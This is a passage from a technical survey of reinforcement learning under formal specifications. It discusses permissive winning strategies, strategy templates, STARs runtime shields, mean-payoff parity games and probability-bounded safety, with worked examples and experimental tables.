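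Palasamudram and colleagues do not use rewards. Their algorithm works in stages and estimates the transition probabilities from simulated plays. In stage *k*, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal strategies from some finite stage onwards. Across nine standard benchmarks, the median stage at which the learned strategies' success rate settled was stage 2. But the stage at which the guarantee begins depends on the unknown probabilities, so a user cannot tell from the theorem whether the algorithm has reached it.

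All these guarantees apply only to the strategy that the learner eventually finds, not to what it does while learning. In the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, the learner sometimes picks a random action from all those available, and the proof requires it to keep doing so. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot that explored this way would collide.

Some practical systems also give up the guarantee for the final strategy. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) uses a fixed discount factor because it gives a better training signal than the theoretically optimal discounting. The learner also receives a reward of −1 when the automaton enters a sink state. This penalty helps it learn from failed attempts, but comes only after it has failed.

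For some specifications, mistakes during learning do no lasting damage. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study *absolute liveness* specifications, such as "visit the charger infinitely often", which a play still satisfies if one adds any finite prefix. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always recover from a mistake, and they use the long-run average reward, which no finite period of learning affects.

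Like Wen and colleagues, they combine a specification with a separate reward. Their learner searches for the strategy with the highest average reward among those that satisfy the specification with the highest possible probability, and they prove that the learner converges without being given the transition probabilities. This can replace a permissive strategy when a robot only has to keep returning to its charger, but not when it must obey the collision rule, because a single mistake during training would violate that rule permanently.

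## How much reward the restriction costs

For a rule such as avoiding collisions, the restriction does not reduce the reward the learner can earn, because the largest winning strategy includes every other winning strategy. But if the system must also do something eventually, some winning strategies lie outside every finite restricted game, and these may earn more than any strategy the learner can find.

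### A game without a best strategy

Wen and colleagues give an example with two vertices, *s*₀ and *s*₁, which both belong to the system. At *s*₀ every move earns 10, whether the system stays there or leaves for *s*₁. At *s*₁ the only move earns nothing. The specification is to reach *s*₁ eventually. If the system remains at *s*₁ for good, leaving *s*₀ after *k* extra steps earns

10 + 10γ + … + 10γᵏ = 10(1 − γᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − γ).

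With γ = 0.9, this is 10 for *k* = 0, about 65 for *k* = 9 and about 99 for *k* = 43. It approaches 100 as *k* grows but never reaches it. Staying forever would earn exactly 100 but violates the specification.

Wen and colleagues conclude that optimal winning strategies need infinite memory. With discounted rewards, no winning strategy is optimal, even with infinite memory, because every winning strategy leaves *s*₀ after some number *k* of extra steps, and leaving one step later would earn 10γᵏ⁺¹ more. (If the system could return from *s*₁ to *s*₀, it would lose only one payment, but postponing that loss would still earn more.) A finite-memory strategy can earn as close to 100 as the designer likes, since it only has to count the extra steps.

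A permissive strategy can still lose most of the reward in this example. The only memoryless winning strategy leaves at once and earns 10. A strategy that allows nothing else is therefore permissive, and a learner confined to it earns 10 out of a possible 100 with γ = 0.9, or out of a possible 1,000 with γ = 0.99. Wen and colleagues also describe a strategy with one bit of memory that allows one extra step, which raises the reward to 19 with γ = 0.9.

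### Why the wait has a limit

The same thing happens whenever a system has to keep returning to a goal. If the restricted game has *N* vertices outside the goal, every play must reach the goal after at most *N* of them in a row, because a longer wait would contain a loop that the play could repeat forever. Any strategy with finite memory therefore imposes a deadline. More memory can move the deadline back but can't remove it. (Strategy templates avoid the deadline by not fixing a list of allowed moves in advance.)

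With discounting, a late deadline costs little. Let every reward lie between 0 and *R*, and let *J* be the best worst-case reward when the system can ignore the goal. Suppose the restricted game lets the system follow a strategy that achieves *J* for its first *K* moves, whatever the environment does. After those moves, the original strategy could have earned at most γᴷ*R*/(1 − γ) more, and the restricted one earns at least 0. The learner can therefore secure at least

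*J* − γᴷ*R*/(1 − γ).

The loss stays below 1% of the largest possible total, *R*/(1 − γ), if γᴷ is below 0.01. This takes 44 moves for γ = 0.9 and 459 moves for γ = 0.99. A designer who wants the learner to give more weight to distant rewards therefore needs a longer counter, which makes the restricted game larger.

### Two experiments with liveness

Wen and colleagues measured the loss of reward by adding liveness requirements to their two-robot problem. They kept the reward of 1 for each move that ends diagonal to the environment robot, with γ = 0.9.

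In one experiment, on a four-by-four grid, the system robot had to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often if the environment robot visited the other two infinitely often. This requirement lowered the learned values to between about 1.5 and 5.5, from between 7.29 and 10 with the collision rule alone. Almost all of this loss was avoidable. As Wen and colleagues point out, the robot can follow its old strategy for any finite number of moves before it turns to the corners, and still win. Some winning strategies therefore earn almost as much as before, but the permissive strategy excludes them.

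The loss was probably so large because of how slugs, the program that computed the strategy, handles liveness. It looks for moves that reach the current goal, bring the system closer to it, or wait for the environment to reach one of its own goals. The system can wait only until the environment reaches that goal. These rules ensure progress, but they also prevent detours that would earn reward.

For another experiment, Wen and colleagues varied the amount of freedom. The system robot had to visit either of the same two corners infinitely often, without any condition on the environment. They first computed a memoryless strategy for this game. They then built six more games, each with a counter for the number of moves since the robot's last visit to one of the corners. The counter has to stay within a limit, so the liveness requirement becomes a safety rule, and each game has a largest winning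 strategy. On a three-by-three grid, the learner achieved the following results:

| Counter limit | Highest learned reward | Learning time (seconds) | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (memoryless strategy) | 5.74 | 9.87 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.70 | 190,000 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16.00 | 330,000 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27.34 | 550,000 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.54 | 830,000 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 83.88 | 1,720,000 |
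| 20 | 9.86 | 275.88 | 5,340,000 |

All six rewards with a counter limit *K* fit the formula

10 − γᴷ/(1 − γᴷ).

The robot earns this much if it is rewarded for every move except each *K*th move after the first. A corner is diagonal only to the centre cell, so the system robot gets no reward for visiting a corner if the environment robot stays on the border. The system robot's best response is to delay each corner visit as long as the counter allows.

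The memoryless strategy fits the formula with *K* = 2. We would expect this if slugs allows only moves that make progress, because a robot that has just stepped out of a corner would have to step straight back.

The loss of reward shrinks quickly as the limit rises, but learning takes longer. Raising the limit from 4 to 6 adds 0.77 to the reward and about 6 seconds of learning. Raising it from 14 to 20 adds only 0.16 to the reward and another 192 seconds of learning. The size of the game explains only part of the extra time. With a limit of 20, the game has at most about 2,400 vertices, as many as the collision game on a six-by-six grid, but learning took almost three times as many iterations as in the collision game.

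### Whether these strategies are permissive

Wen and colleagues call all seven strategies permissive, but some do not include every memoryless winning strategy, which the paper's definition requires.

The memoryless strategy fails because, as in the three-vertex game, two memoryless winning strategies can form a losing loop when combined. Suppose the environment robot moves back and forth between the lower left corner and the cell above it, while the system robot is on the right edge. One winning strategy takes the system robot up from the middle of that edge to the upper right corner, then along the top to the upper left corner, which is a goal. Another takes it down from the upper right corner through the middle to the lower right corner, which is also a goal. A memoryless strategy that included both would let the robot go up and down forever without reaching either goal, so no memoryless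 strategy for this game is permissive.

A low counter limit excludes slow strategies. For example, the robot can travel from the upper left corner to the lower right one along the left and bottom edges, and pause at two cells on the way whenever the environment robot is in the upper right corner. With suitable evasive moves, this is a memoryless winning strategy, but it can take six moves between goals, so a limit of 4 excludes it. A limit of 57 would certainly be high enough for a permissive strategy, because the robot is away from both goals in only 56 of the system's 72 vertices, and a memoryless winning strategy cannot repeat any of them between visits to the goals. Some of the limits between 6 and 20 may also be too low.

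All seven strategies are winning, so the specification still holds in every case. The counter limits can also be compared fairly, since each larger limit allows everything the smaller ones do. But a learner confined to a strategy that fails the definition is not guaranteed to do as well as the best memoryless winning strategy. The low reward in the first row therefore reflects how slugs handles liveness, and a strategy that met the definition could have earned more.

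### Long-run average reward

With discounting, reward lost far in the future counts for almost nothing. If the learner instead maximizes long-run average reward, a late visit to the goal counts as much as an early one.

As with mean penalties, reaching the best average can then require unbounded memory. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues give an example with two vertices. The system receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays at one vertex, but it must visit the other infinitely often, and each visit takes one step with no reward. If it collects *k* rewards per round, its average is *k*/(*k* + 1), and finite memory limits *k*. A strategy that collects one reward in the first round, two in the second and so on averages (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 3) after *n* rounds, which tends to 1. So an optimal strategy exists here, unlike in the discounted game.

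The average reward also improves more slowly than the discounted reward as the limit rises. If the robot on the three-by-three grid misses one reward in every *K* moves, it loses 1/*K* of its average reward. The limit must be above 100 to keep this loss below 1%, whereas a limit of 23 is enough for the discounted reward with γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, the fraction of discounted reward lost also approaches 1/*K*.

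Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005), in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, study this combination of an average reward and a parity condition in general. In their example, the system can alternate between two vertices that earn 10 each, but it must keep visiting a third that earns only 2. The only memoryless winning strategy visits the third vertex every second step and averages 6. Ever longer rounds bring the average to 10. A strategy with *k* memory values can achieve at most 10 − 8/(3*k*). (The paper prints a plus sign here by mistake.)

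They prove that the system has an optimal strategy in every such game, although it may need infinite memory. The strategy alternates between maximizing the average and making sure the parity condition holds. Each maximizing phase is long enough to outweigh the reward lost since the last one, and the phases get longer without limit. Their algorithm computes the best averages by solving smaller games of the same kind.

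Finite memory can still reach any target below the optimum in these examples. To test whether the system can guarantee an average of at least *x*, one can subtract *x* from every reward and check whether it can guarantee an average of at least 0. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) proves that a finite-memory strategy can guarantee this if and only if the system can satisfy the parity condition while keeping its running total above some fixed negative number. This is because a finite-memory strategy produces a finite graph, and if the graph contained a loop with a negative total, the opponent could repeat it forever and push the average below 0.

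In the two-vertex game with a target of 0.9, each rewarded step adds 0.1 to the total and each unrewarded step subtracts 0.9. Nine rewarded steps per round are enough to keep the total from falling over time. With a target of 1, rewarded steps add nothing and the total falls by 1 every round, so no finite memory is enough.

*Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) proves that if some finite-memory strategy is optimal in a mean-payoff parity game, then some memoryless strategy is optimal too. If no memoryless strategy is optimal, a designer can get closer to the optimum by adding memory, but no finite amount will reach it.

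### Learning the average while satisfying a parity condition

These results assume known rewards. In *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) ask what a learner can achieve when it must discover the rewards and its actions have random outcomes. The learner knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities, but not the exact probabilities.

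For safety rules, one can remove the unsafe actions first and learn afterwards, but this doesn't carry over to parity conditions. If one first turns the parity condition into a safety rule, as Bernet and colleagues do, the learned strategy can be arbitrarily far from optimal. In a small game, for example, the system earns 1 per step at a vertex with priority 1 and can stay there. Its only other option is a loop through *L* vertices that earn no reward, one with priority 0 and the rest with priority 2. Because only one vertex has priority 1, the counter of Bernet and colleagues allows just one visit to it per round. The average reward is then 1/(*L* + 1), or 0.01 for *L* = 99, while strategies that stay longer can get arbitrarily close to 1. The designer could raise the counter's limit, but the limit needed depends on *L* and on how much of the reward the learner may lose.

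Křetínský and colleagues instead interleave learning with satisfying the parity condition. Their main results are for a region in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other with probability 1. For any small ε and δ, they construct two kinds of strategy whose average reward is within ε of the best achievable value with probability at least 1 − δ:

- A finite-memory strategy satisfies the parity condition with probability 1. In their example, it estimates the unknown probabilities, then plays the better-paid action for a large number of steps, plays the action that serves the parity condition once, and repeats this forever.
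- An infinite-memory strategy satisfies the parity condition on every play, including plays that have probability 0. It plays the better-paid action in longer and longer episodes. If an episode passes without a visit to the state that the parity condition requires, it switches for good to a strategy that is certain to win. The episodes grow fast enough to keep the probability of ever switching small.

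The best achievable value differs between the two cases because a strategy that is allowed to fail with probability 0 has more options than one that must never fail.

Infinite memory here mainly means a number that keeps growing, along with the learner's statistics. In the two-vertex game, a strategy that lengthens its stay by one step per round has taken 5,150 steps by the time its counter reaches 100. A computer can easily store such a number. But an unbounded counter is an obstacle for the method of Wen and colleagues, because each value of the counter needs its own vertices in the restricted game, and a table of Q-values can cover only finitely many vertices.

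A parity condition can also limit how long the agent may explore. Křetínský and colleagues give an example with two regions where the agent could settle, connected only through a state with priority 1. To satisfy the parity condition, the agent must eventually stop crossing this state and commit to one region, so it has only finitely many chances to compare them and may choose the worse one. They prove that no learning strategy can guarantee a near-optimal average reward with probability 1 in this example, even with infinite memory.

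The restricted game for the three-vertex example has the same difficulty. Once the play makes its one detour through *c*, it can never return to the part of the game where the detour is still available. The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the learner to try every allowed move infinitely often, which it cannot do in a single play. It has to start new plays, which is easy in a simulator but may not be possible for a robot already at work.

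Optimal strategies can need more memory against an opponent than against chance. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) constructs an objective for which memoryless randomized strategies are optimal in every Markov decision process, for both maximizing and minimizing players. In two-player games without chance, however, the maximizing player needs infinite memory to play optimally, even if it can randomize its moves.

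## Strategy templates: conditions on the long run in place of a list of allowed moves

A permissive strategy with finite memory limits how long the learner can put off a goal, because it specifies the allowed moves at every step. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) avoids this limit with *strategy templates*, which set conditions on how often a play takes certain moves in the long run instead of listing allowed moves. Any strategy that meets the conditions wins, however long it puts off the goal.

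### Three kinds of condition

A template can contain three kinds of condition on the system's moves:

- *Unsafe* moves: the system never takes them.
- *Co-live* moves: the system takes them only finitely often.
- *Live groups*: a live group is a set of moves, which may start at different vertices. If a play visits any of these starting vertices infinitely often, it must also take at least one move of the group infinitely often.

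For a move *e* and a live group *H*, the conditions in temporal logic are □¬*e*, ◇□¬*e* ("from some point on, never again") and □◇(start of *H*) → □◇*H*. A strategy *follows* a template if every play it allows meets all the conditions.

The template for the three-vertex game has a single condition, that *a* → *c* is co-live. After the start, a play can reach *c* only by this move, so it takes the move finitely often exactly when it visits *c* finitely often. The template therefore contains every winning strategy of this game. The counter-based permissive strategy allows only one detour through *c*, whereas the template contains strategies that allow any fixed number of detours. It also contains strategies with no fixed limit, such as one that lets the play stay at *b* for any number *n* of steps at the start and then allows *n* detours.

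This is consistent with the proof that the game has no largest winning strategy, because the template is a set of strategies, and no strategy in the set allows all the plays that the others allow.

### Computing a template

For a safety specification, the unsafe moves are the system's moves out of the winning region, and the template needs no other conditions. For a specification of the form "visit a goal infinitely often", the algorithm builds live groups outward from the goal:

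1. Find the winning region, mark the system's moves out of it as unsafe, and ignore the rest of the graph.
2. Let *X* be the set of goal vertices. Add every vertex whose moves all lead into *X*, and repeat until there are no more.
3. Find the system's vertices outside *X* that have a move into *X*. All their moves into *X* form one live group. Add these vertices to *X*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *X* is the whole winning region.

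Suppose a robot is alone on a grid and must keep returning to its charger. The first group consists of the moves from neighbouring cells to the charger, the second of the moves from cells two steps away to cells one step away, and so on. Every play that follows the template returns to the charger infinitely often. To see why, let *k* be the smallest distance from the charger that the play visits infinitely often. If *k* were larger than 0, the template would require the play to take moves of the *k*th group infinitely often. Each of these moves ends at distance *k* − 1, so *k* would not be the smallest.

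If the system must eventually stay among certain vertices, the algorithm finds the region where the system can stay among them forever and marks the moves out of this region as co-live. It also marks as co-live moves elsewhere that could keep the play from reaching the region. For parity games, Anand and colleagues combine both constructions in a recursive algorithm.

With *n* vertices, *m* moves and priorities up to *d*, computing a template takes O(*m*) time for safety, O(*nm*) for the two simple long-run specifications and *n*^(*d* + O(1)) for parity. Standard algorithms for finding the winning region have the same bounds, so computing a template takes essentially no extra time. Quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games have a better worst-case bound. The template needs no extra vertices for a counter because its conditions refer to moves of the original graph.

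The system can easily obtain one ordinary winning strategy from such a template by dropping all unsafe and co-live moves and rotating through the remaining moves at each vertex.

### Winning strategies that templates exclude

A safety template contains every winning strategy, but other templates may not. In an example from Anand and colleagues, the system has to keep visiting a goal *g*. From *u* it can go straight to *g* or to *w*, where the environment chooses between *g* and a return to *u*. From *g* the play can return to *u*. One winning strategy tries *w* first and goes straight to *g* only if the environment has just sent the play back. This strategy doesn't follow the template's live group {*u* → *g*}, because if the environment always chooses *g*, the play visits *u* infinitely often and never takes *u* → *g*.

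This strategy needs memory, but a small change to the game gives a memoryless example. Let the environment's other move at *w* lead to a new system vertex *z*, with moves to *g* and *u*. The strategy that always takes *u* → *w* and *z* → *g* is memoryless and winning. The live group is now {*u* → *g*, *z* → *g*}, and the play *u*, *w*, *g*, *u*, *w*, *g*, … takes neither move. A template can therefore exclude a memoryless winning strategy, which a permissive strategy must not do.

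Co-live conditions can also exclude strategies that rely on the environment's cooperation for as long as it lasts. Suppose the system can stay at a safe vertex or visit a second one, from which the environment can send the play to a bad vertex. The specification allows only finitely many visits to the bad vertex. The system can win by repeatedly visiting the second vertex until the environment first sends the play to the bad one, and then staying away. The template excludes this strategy because the visits to the second vertex would continue forever if the environment never sent the play to the bad one.

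These exclusions reduce the achievable discounted reward only slightly. The conditions concern only the long run, so a strategy can copy any winning strategy for its first *n* moves, switch to one that follows the template, and still follow the template overall. The loss shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, and the designer can make *n* as large as they like. In the game of Wen and colleagues where a permissive strategy could limit the learner to 10 out of a possible 100, the template contains strategies that earn as close to 100 as desired.

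Anand and colleagues note that an earlier construction by Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz captures every winning strategy. Its templates are more complicated and take longer to compute, and combining several of them eliminates many solutions that the simpler templates keep.

### Several specifications at once

To combine templates for several specifications on the same graph, one simply imposes all their conditions together. A designer who gives a working robot a new task only has to compute the template for that task and add it to the old one. The conditions can conflict in two ways:

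- At some vertex, every move is unsafe or co-live.
- At some vertex where moves of a live group start, all of those moves are unsafe or co-live.

A play can then meet the conditions only if it eventually stops visiting that vertex. The algorithm of Anand and colleagues adds this requirement to every specification and computes the templates again. The result is always correct, but the algorithm may miss solutions.

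For example, suppose one specification allows only finitely many visits to *y*, and the other requires the system to visit *y* infinitely often or eventually stay at *x* forever. Staying at *x* satisfies both. But the second template has a live group of moves towards *y*, and the first template makes the same moves co-live. The algorithm therefore forbids staying at *x* and reports that the system cannot win from anywhere, although it can win from everywhere.

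Such failures did not occur in tests of PeSTel, a program that implements these algorithms. The researchers added random parity conditions to more than 1,400 games based on a synthesis competition. PeSTel found the complete winning region in every game it finished, and it ran out of time in at most two. When it received all the conditions at once, it took 60 milliseconds on average, compared with 47 for GenZiel, an exact algorithm. When the conditions arrived one by one, PeSTel took 91 milliseconds and GenZiel, which had to start again each time, took 208.

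Templates also help with the temporary faults that Bernet and colleagues had in mind. If a move becomes unavailable, the system can mark it as unsafe and continue with the other moves, unless this creates a conflict. In a test on over 200 games, most had no conflict even when a random 30% of moves failed.

### Why a template cannot filter single moves

Templates have a drawback for reinforcement learning. The argument that a learner inside a permissive strategy always satisfies its specification relies on a list of allowed moves, but a template rules out individual moves only by marking them unsafe. The three-vertex game has no unsafe moves, so a learner that only avoids unsafe moves can do anything. If *a* → *c* earns a reward, the learner will learn to go round the loop *a*, *c*, *b* forever. This breaks the co-live condition, although no single trip round the loop does.

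A mechanism must therefore track the play and ensure that the learner meets the long-run conditions. Rotating through the remaining moves would meet these conditions, but the reward would then have no influence on what the system does.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Follow the STARs*. They take a trained policy and adjust the probability it gives each action while it runs. STARs stands for "Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields". The policy acts in a Markov decision process, so the template's conditions apply to actions in states instead of moves at vertices.

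Suppose the agent is in state *q* and the policy gives action *a* the probability μ(*a*). The method first replaces this number with

- 0 if *a* is unsafe in *q*
- μ(*a*) − η · *k* if *a* is co-live in *q*, where *k* is the number of times the agent has already taken *a* in *q*
- μ(*a*) + η · *k* if *a* belongs to a live group, where *k* is the number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took an action from the group
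- μ(*a*) in all other cases.

The *enforcement parameter* η, a positive number, sets how strongly the counters affect the policy. The method then sets negative numbers to 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Finally, it sets every probability at or below a small threshold θ to 0 and rescales again.

In the three-vertex game, suppose the policy takes *a* → *c* with probability 0.9, with η = 0.1 and θ = 0.01. That probability falls to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after five detours, 0.5 after eight, and 0 after nine. With η = 0.001, the agent can make up to 899 detours.

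Live groups work in the opposite direction. Suppose a robot stays at a profitable place with probability 0.99 and goes to its charger with probability 0.01. With η = 0.01, the probability of staying falls to about one half after 100 visits without charging. With θ = 0.05, it becomes 0 after 1,880 such visits, so the robot must then go to its charger.

The wait therefore has a limit again. Anand and colleagues prove that, for fixed η and θ, no live-group counter can exceed the larger of 1 and (1/θ − 1)/η. But the limit no longer affects the size of the game, because the program only has to store a number. An operator can also change η while the robot is running, for example to send it to its charger sooner when the battery is low. The long-run guarantee still holds after any finite number of such changes, because the conditions do not depend on any finite part of the play.

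### What the theorems guarantee

The corrected policy always follows the template. It never takes unsafe actions, and it takes each co-live action at most about 1/η times. If the agent kept visiting the starting states of a live group without taking an action from it, the counter would rise until all other actions fell below the threshold. The proof assumes that the original policy gives every available action a positive probability, since otherwise there might be no probability left to rescale. A designer can ensure this by adding a small amount to each probability.

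The computation requires the set of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. If it treats chance as an opponent, every play from the winning region satisfies the specification. If it treats chance as random, the specification holds with probability 1, and the winning region may contain more states.

The reward can stay close to that of the original policy. For every ε > 0, there are values of η and θ for which the corrected policy loses less than ε. The theorem has different assumptions for the two kinds of reward:

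- For discounted reward, every state must belong to the winning region.
- For average reward, the state space must also be strongly connected, so that the agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability. For parity conditions beyond "visit a goal infinitely often", the agent must also be able to get from every state with an odd priority to one with a more important even priority.

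The discounted case holds because a small η hardly changes the policy during the early steps, which account for most of the discounted reward, and the method can enforce the specification later. Without the assumption about the winning region, the original policy might get its reward from unsafe actions, which the method has to remove.

For average reward, the states must be connected. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in one room, and a one-way door leads to a second room where the reward is 0. If the specification requires the agent to keep visiting a goal in the second room, every policy that satisfies it averages 0, and no choice of η can bring that close to the original average of 1.

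The proof for average reward also shows how small η may have to be. The method changes the probabilities in proportion to η times the counters, so the counters must stay small on average. They do because the original policy sometimes takes the live actions by chance. If it takes them with probability at least *p* wherever they are available, the expected sum of the counters is at most 1/*p*². For *p* = 0.01 this bound is 10,000, so η may have to be well below 1/10,000.

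This reliance on chance makes the average-reward theorem less impressive than it seems. Anand and colleagues point out that, under these assumptions, a policy that gives every action a positive probability already satisfies the specification with probability 1, because it visits every state infinitely often. The correction can still guarantee that every play satisfies the specification, and it can make visits to the goal more frequent. In the conference version of *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) prove that when the template treats chance as an opponent, for any frequency up to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of states, some η and θ make every play visit states with even priorities at least that often. The parameters that achieve a high frequency may not keep the reward within ε.

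### Experiments with corrected policies

The researchers tested this trade-off on 383 random square grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells and random walls. For each grid, they first computed a policy with the highest average reward, ignoring the goal. They then applied the correction and let the robot take 100,000 steps from a random start. The rewards were close to the goal region in 194 grids and far from it in the other 189.

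As η increased, the robot visited the goal more often and earned less reward. Both effects were stronger in the grids where the goal was far away, because each trip kept the robot away from its rewards for longer.

For comparison, the researchers perturbed the original policy at random. A perturbed robot also keeps reaching the goal, but only by wandering around. At a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited the goal much more often. Visits remained very rare even with more random perturbation, whereas a larger η made them more frequent but reduced the reward somewhat.

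Random perturbation is a weak baseline. A simple program that moved to the goal at fixed intervals and then returned to the rewards would have been a harder test. The researchers did not compare STARs with the most similar earlier methods because the software was not available.

The conference version adds a test of scale with Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together. The specification required them to keep making soups that met extra recipe conditions. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the correction took up to about an hour, but this happens only once, before the agents start work.

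A third test used a simulated lunar lander. The researchers trained it to land safely anywhere, and then used STARs to steer it to a randomly placed pad. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, but the template used only a 60 × 60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moves the lander by one cell. In 200 runs for each method, the results were:

| Method | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on it |
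|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety conditions only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety conditions in the second row kept the lander inside the environment and stopped it from landing outside the pad area, but didn't guide it to the pad. Most of the improvement came from the live groups. The theorems don't apply here because the grid doesn't accurately model how the lander moves. In 13% of the runs, the lander still failed to land on the pad.

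### Training first and correcting afterwards

In all these tests, the policy was fully trained before STARs began correcting it. Wen and colleagues restrict the learner from its first step, so it never breaks the specification and can adapt to the moves it is allowed. STARs protect only the finished policy, so an agent trained in the real world can still collide while it learns. The agent also trains without knowing about the goal, so it never learns the highest-reward route there.

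Correcting a finished policy lets a designer change the specification without retraining. It is also less risky for liveness specifications, because no finite training period can violate them. Anand and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The designer first removes the unsafe actions and trains the agent within the winning region, which also meets the assumption of the discounted-reward theorem. STARs then enforce the long-run conditions.

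One could also keep the counters running during training, but the learner would then need their values as part of its state. This would bring back the large games that templates were meant to avoid.

### When both players move at once

Two robots in the same room usually move at the same time instead of taking turns. In *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, Anand and colleagues extend templates to such *concurrent* games. In their example, two robots each move clockwise or anticlockwise around a small grid, and the controlled robot's goal is to occupy a green cell alone. The other robot can always prevent this if the controlled robot chooses its direction by a fixed rule, but the controlled robot succeeds with probability 1 if it chooses at random.

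The conditions must therefore apply to probabilities. The system can give a live action a positive probability at every visit and still never take it. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the chance of this is 29%. A live group therefore requires the probabilities of the relevant actions to add up to infinity over all visits, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … do. For every action the opponent might choose, the system must give enough probability to the actions that make progress against it. For co-live actions, the sum must be finite.

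These templates cover safety, "visit infinitely often" and "eventually stay" objectives, but not parity objectives in general. As in turn-based games, only the safety templates contain every winning strategy.

Conflicts between templates were more common than in the earlier tests. The researchers added random specifications to each of four games. When they added one "visit infinitely often" specification to another, up to 36% of the combinations conflicted, depending on the size of the goal set. "Eventually stay" specifications caused more conflicts.

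The researchers also let the controlled robot adjust its probabilities to the other robot's observed habits while it followed the template. A controlled robot that chose both directions with equal probability generally needed about three steps to reach a green cell alone. In 10,000 simulations for each setting, the adaptive robot was often noticeably faster when the other robot favoured one direction.

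## Safety as a bound on probability

When a robot's moves have random outcomes, a safety rule that must hold on every play can be too strict. On a slippery floor, every route past a pit may carry a small chance of falling in. The removal algorithm for safety games treats random outcomes as an opponent's moves, so it blocks all such routes, however small the risk. A designer can instead require the probability of ever reaching a bad state, from a fixed initial state, to be at most a chosen limit λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the original safety rule, which always has a largest winning strategy, but when λ is between 0 and 1, a largest safe strategy may not exist, even though the robot still only has to avoid bad states.

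### Three safe policies and an unsafe one

In an example from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), the agent picks action *a* or *b* in state *s*₀ and action *c* or *d* in state *s*₁. The bound λ on the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.3. The policy that picks *a* and *c* is unsafe because it reaches the bad state with probability 0.36. The other three deterministic memoryless policies are safe.

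For example, the following probabilities give this result. Action *a* leads to *s*₁ with probability 0.6, and *b* leads there with probability 0.4. From *s*₁, *c* leads to the bad state with probability 0.6, and *d* leads there with probability 0.4. All other outcomes are harmless.

| In *s*₀ | In *s*₁ | Probability of reaching the bad state | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *c* | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | No |
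| *a* | *d* | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Yes |
| *b* | *c* | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Yes |
| *b* | *d* | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Yes |

Each of the four actions occurs in at least one safe policy. A memoryless strategy that includes all three safe policies must therefore allow all four actions, so it also allows the unsafe policy. A designer can drop *a* or *c*, but neither of the resulting strategies includes the other.

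Memory helps here, as in the three-vertex game, because a strategy can allow both actions in *s*₀, then only *d* after *a*, but both *c* and *d* after *b*. This strategy includes all three safe policies, and no policy that follows it fails with probability above 0.24.

But it still excludes some safe randomized policies. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between *a* and *b*, and then always takes *c*. It fails with probability ½ × 0.36 + ½ × 0.24 = 0.30, which is just within the limit. If *a* and *c* give the highest rewards, this policy may collect more reward than any of the three deterministic ones.

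### Conflict sets

Junges and colleagues work with memoryless strategies, which they call *permissive schedulers*. To describe all safe deterministic policies at once, one can list the combinations of actions that a policy must avoid. A *conflict set* is a set of actions such that every deterministic policy that uses all of them is unsafe. It is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is a conflict set. The example has one minimal conflict set, {*a*, *c*}. (The paper's printed definition asks for only one unsafe policy that uses the set, but its proof needs every such policy to be unsafe.)

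The list can be exponentially long. Junges and colleagues construct a chain of *n* states, with *n* even and the bad state at the end. In each state, a cautious action moves the agent one step along the chain with probability ½ and otherwise moves it permanently to a harmless state. A reckless action always moves it one step along. A policy that is reckless in *k* states reaches the bad state with probability (½)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the limit is (½)^(*n*/2 + 1), a policy is unsafe exactly when it is reckless in at least *n*/2 states.

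Any choice of *n*/2 reckless actions is therefore a minimal conflict set. There are 6 such sets for *n* = 4 and 184,756 for *n* = 20.

Junges and colleagues take this as strong evidence that describing all safe policies exactly is not feasible. But the lemma only concerns lists of conflict sets. In this chain, a strategy with memory could count the reckless actions so far and block the next one when the count reaches *n*/2 − 1. Keeping this count requires only *n*/2 memory values.

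### Learning in rounds

Junges and colleagues avoid the long list by computing one safe permissive scheduler at a time. In their setting, the designer knows the transition probabilities but only a lower and an upper bound on the cost of each action. The agent discovers the actual cost by taking the action. The aim is to find the safe way to reach a goal that has the lowest cost.

A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, finds the scheduler. For each state *s* and action *a*, a variable *y*(*s*, *a*) is true if the scheduler allows *a* in *s*. A number *p*(*s*) between 0 and 1 bounds the probability of reaching a bad state from *s*. The conditions are:

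- *p* is at most λ in the initial state.
- *p* is 1 in every bad state.
- The scheduler allows at least one action in every state.
- If *y*(*s*, *a*) is true, then *p*(*s*) ≥ Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *p*(*s′*), where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′* and P gives their probabilities.

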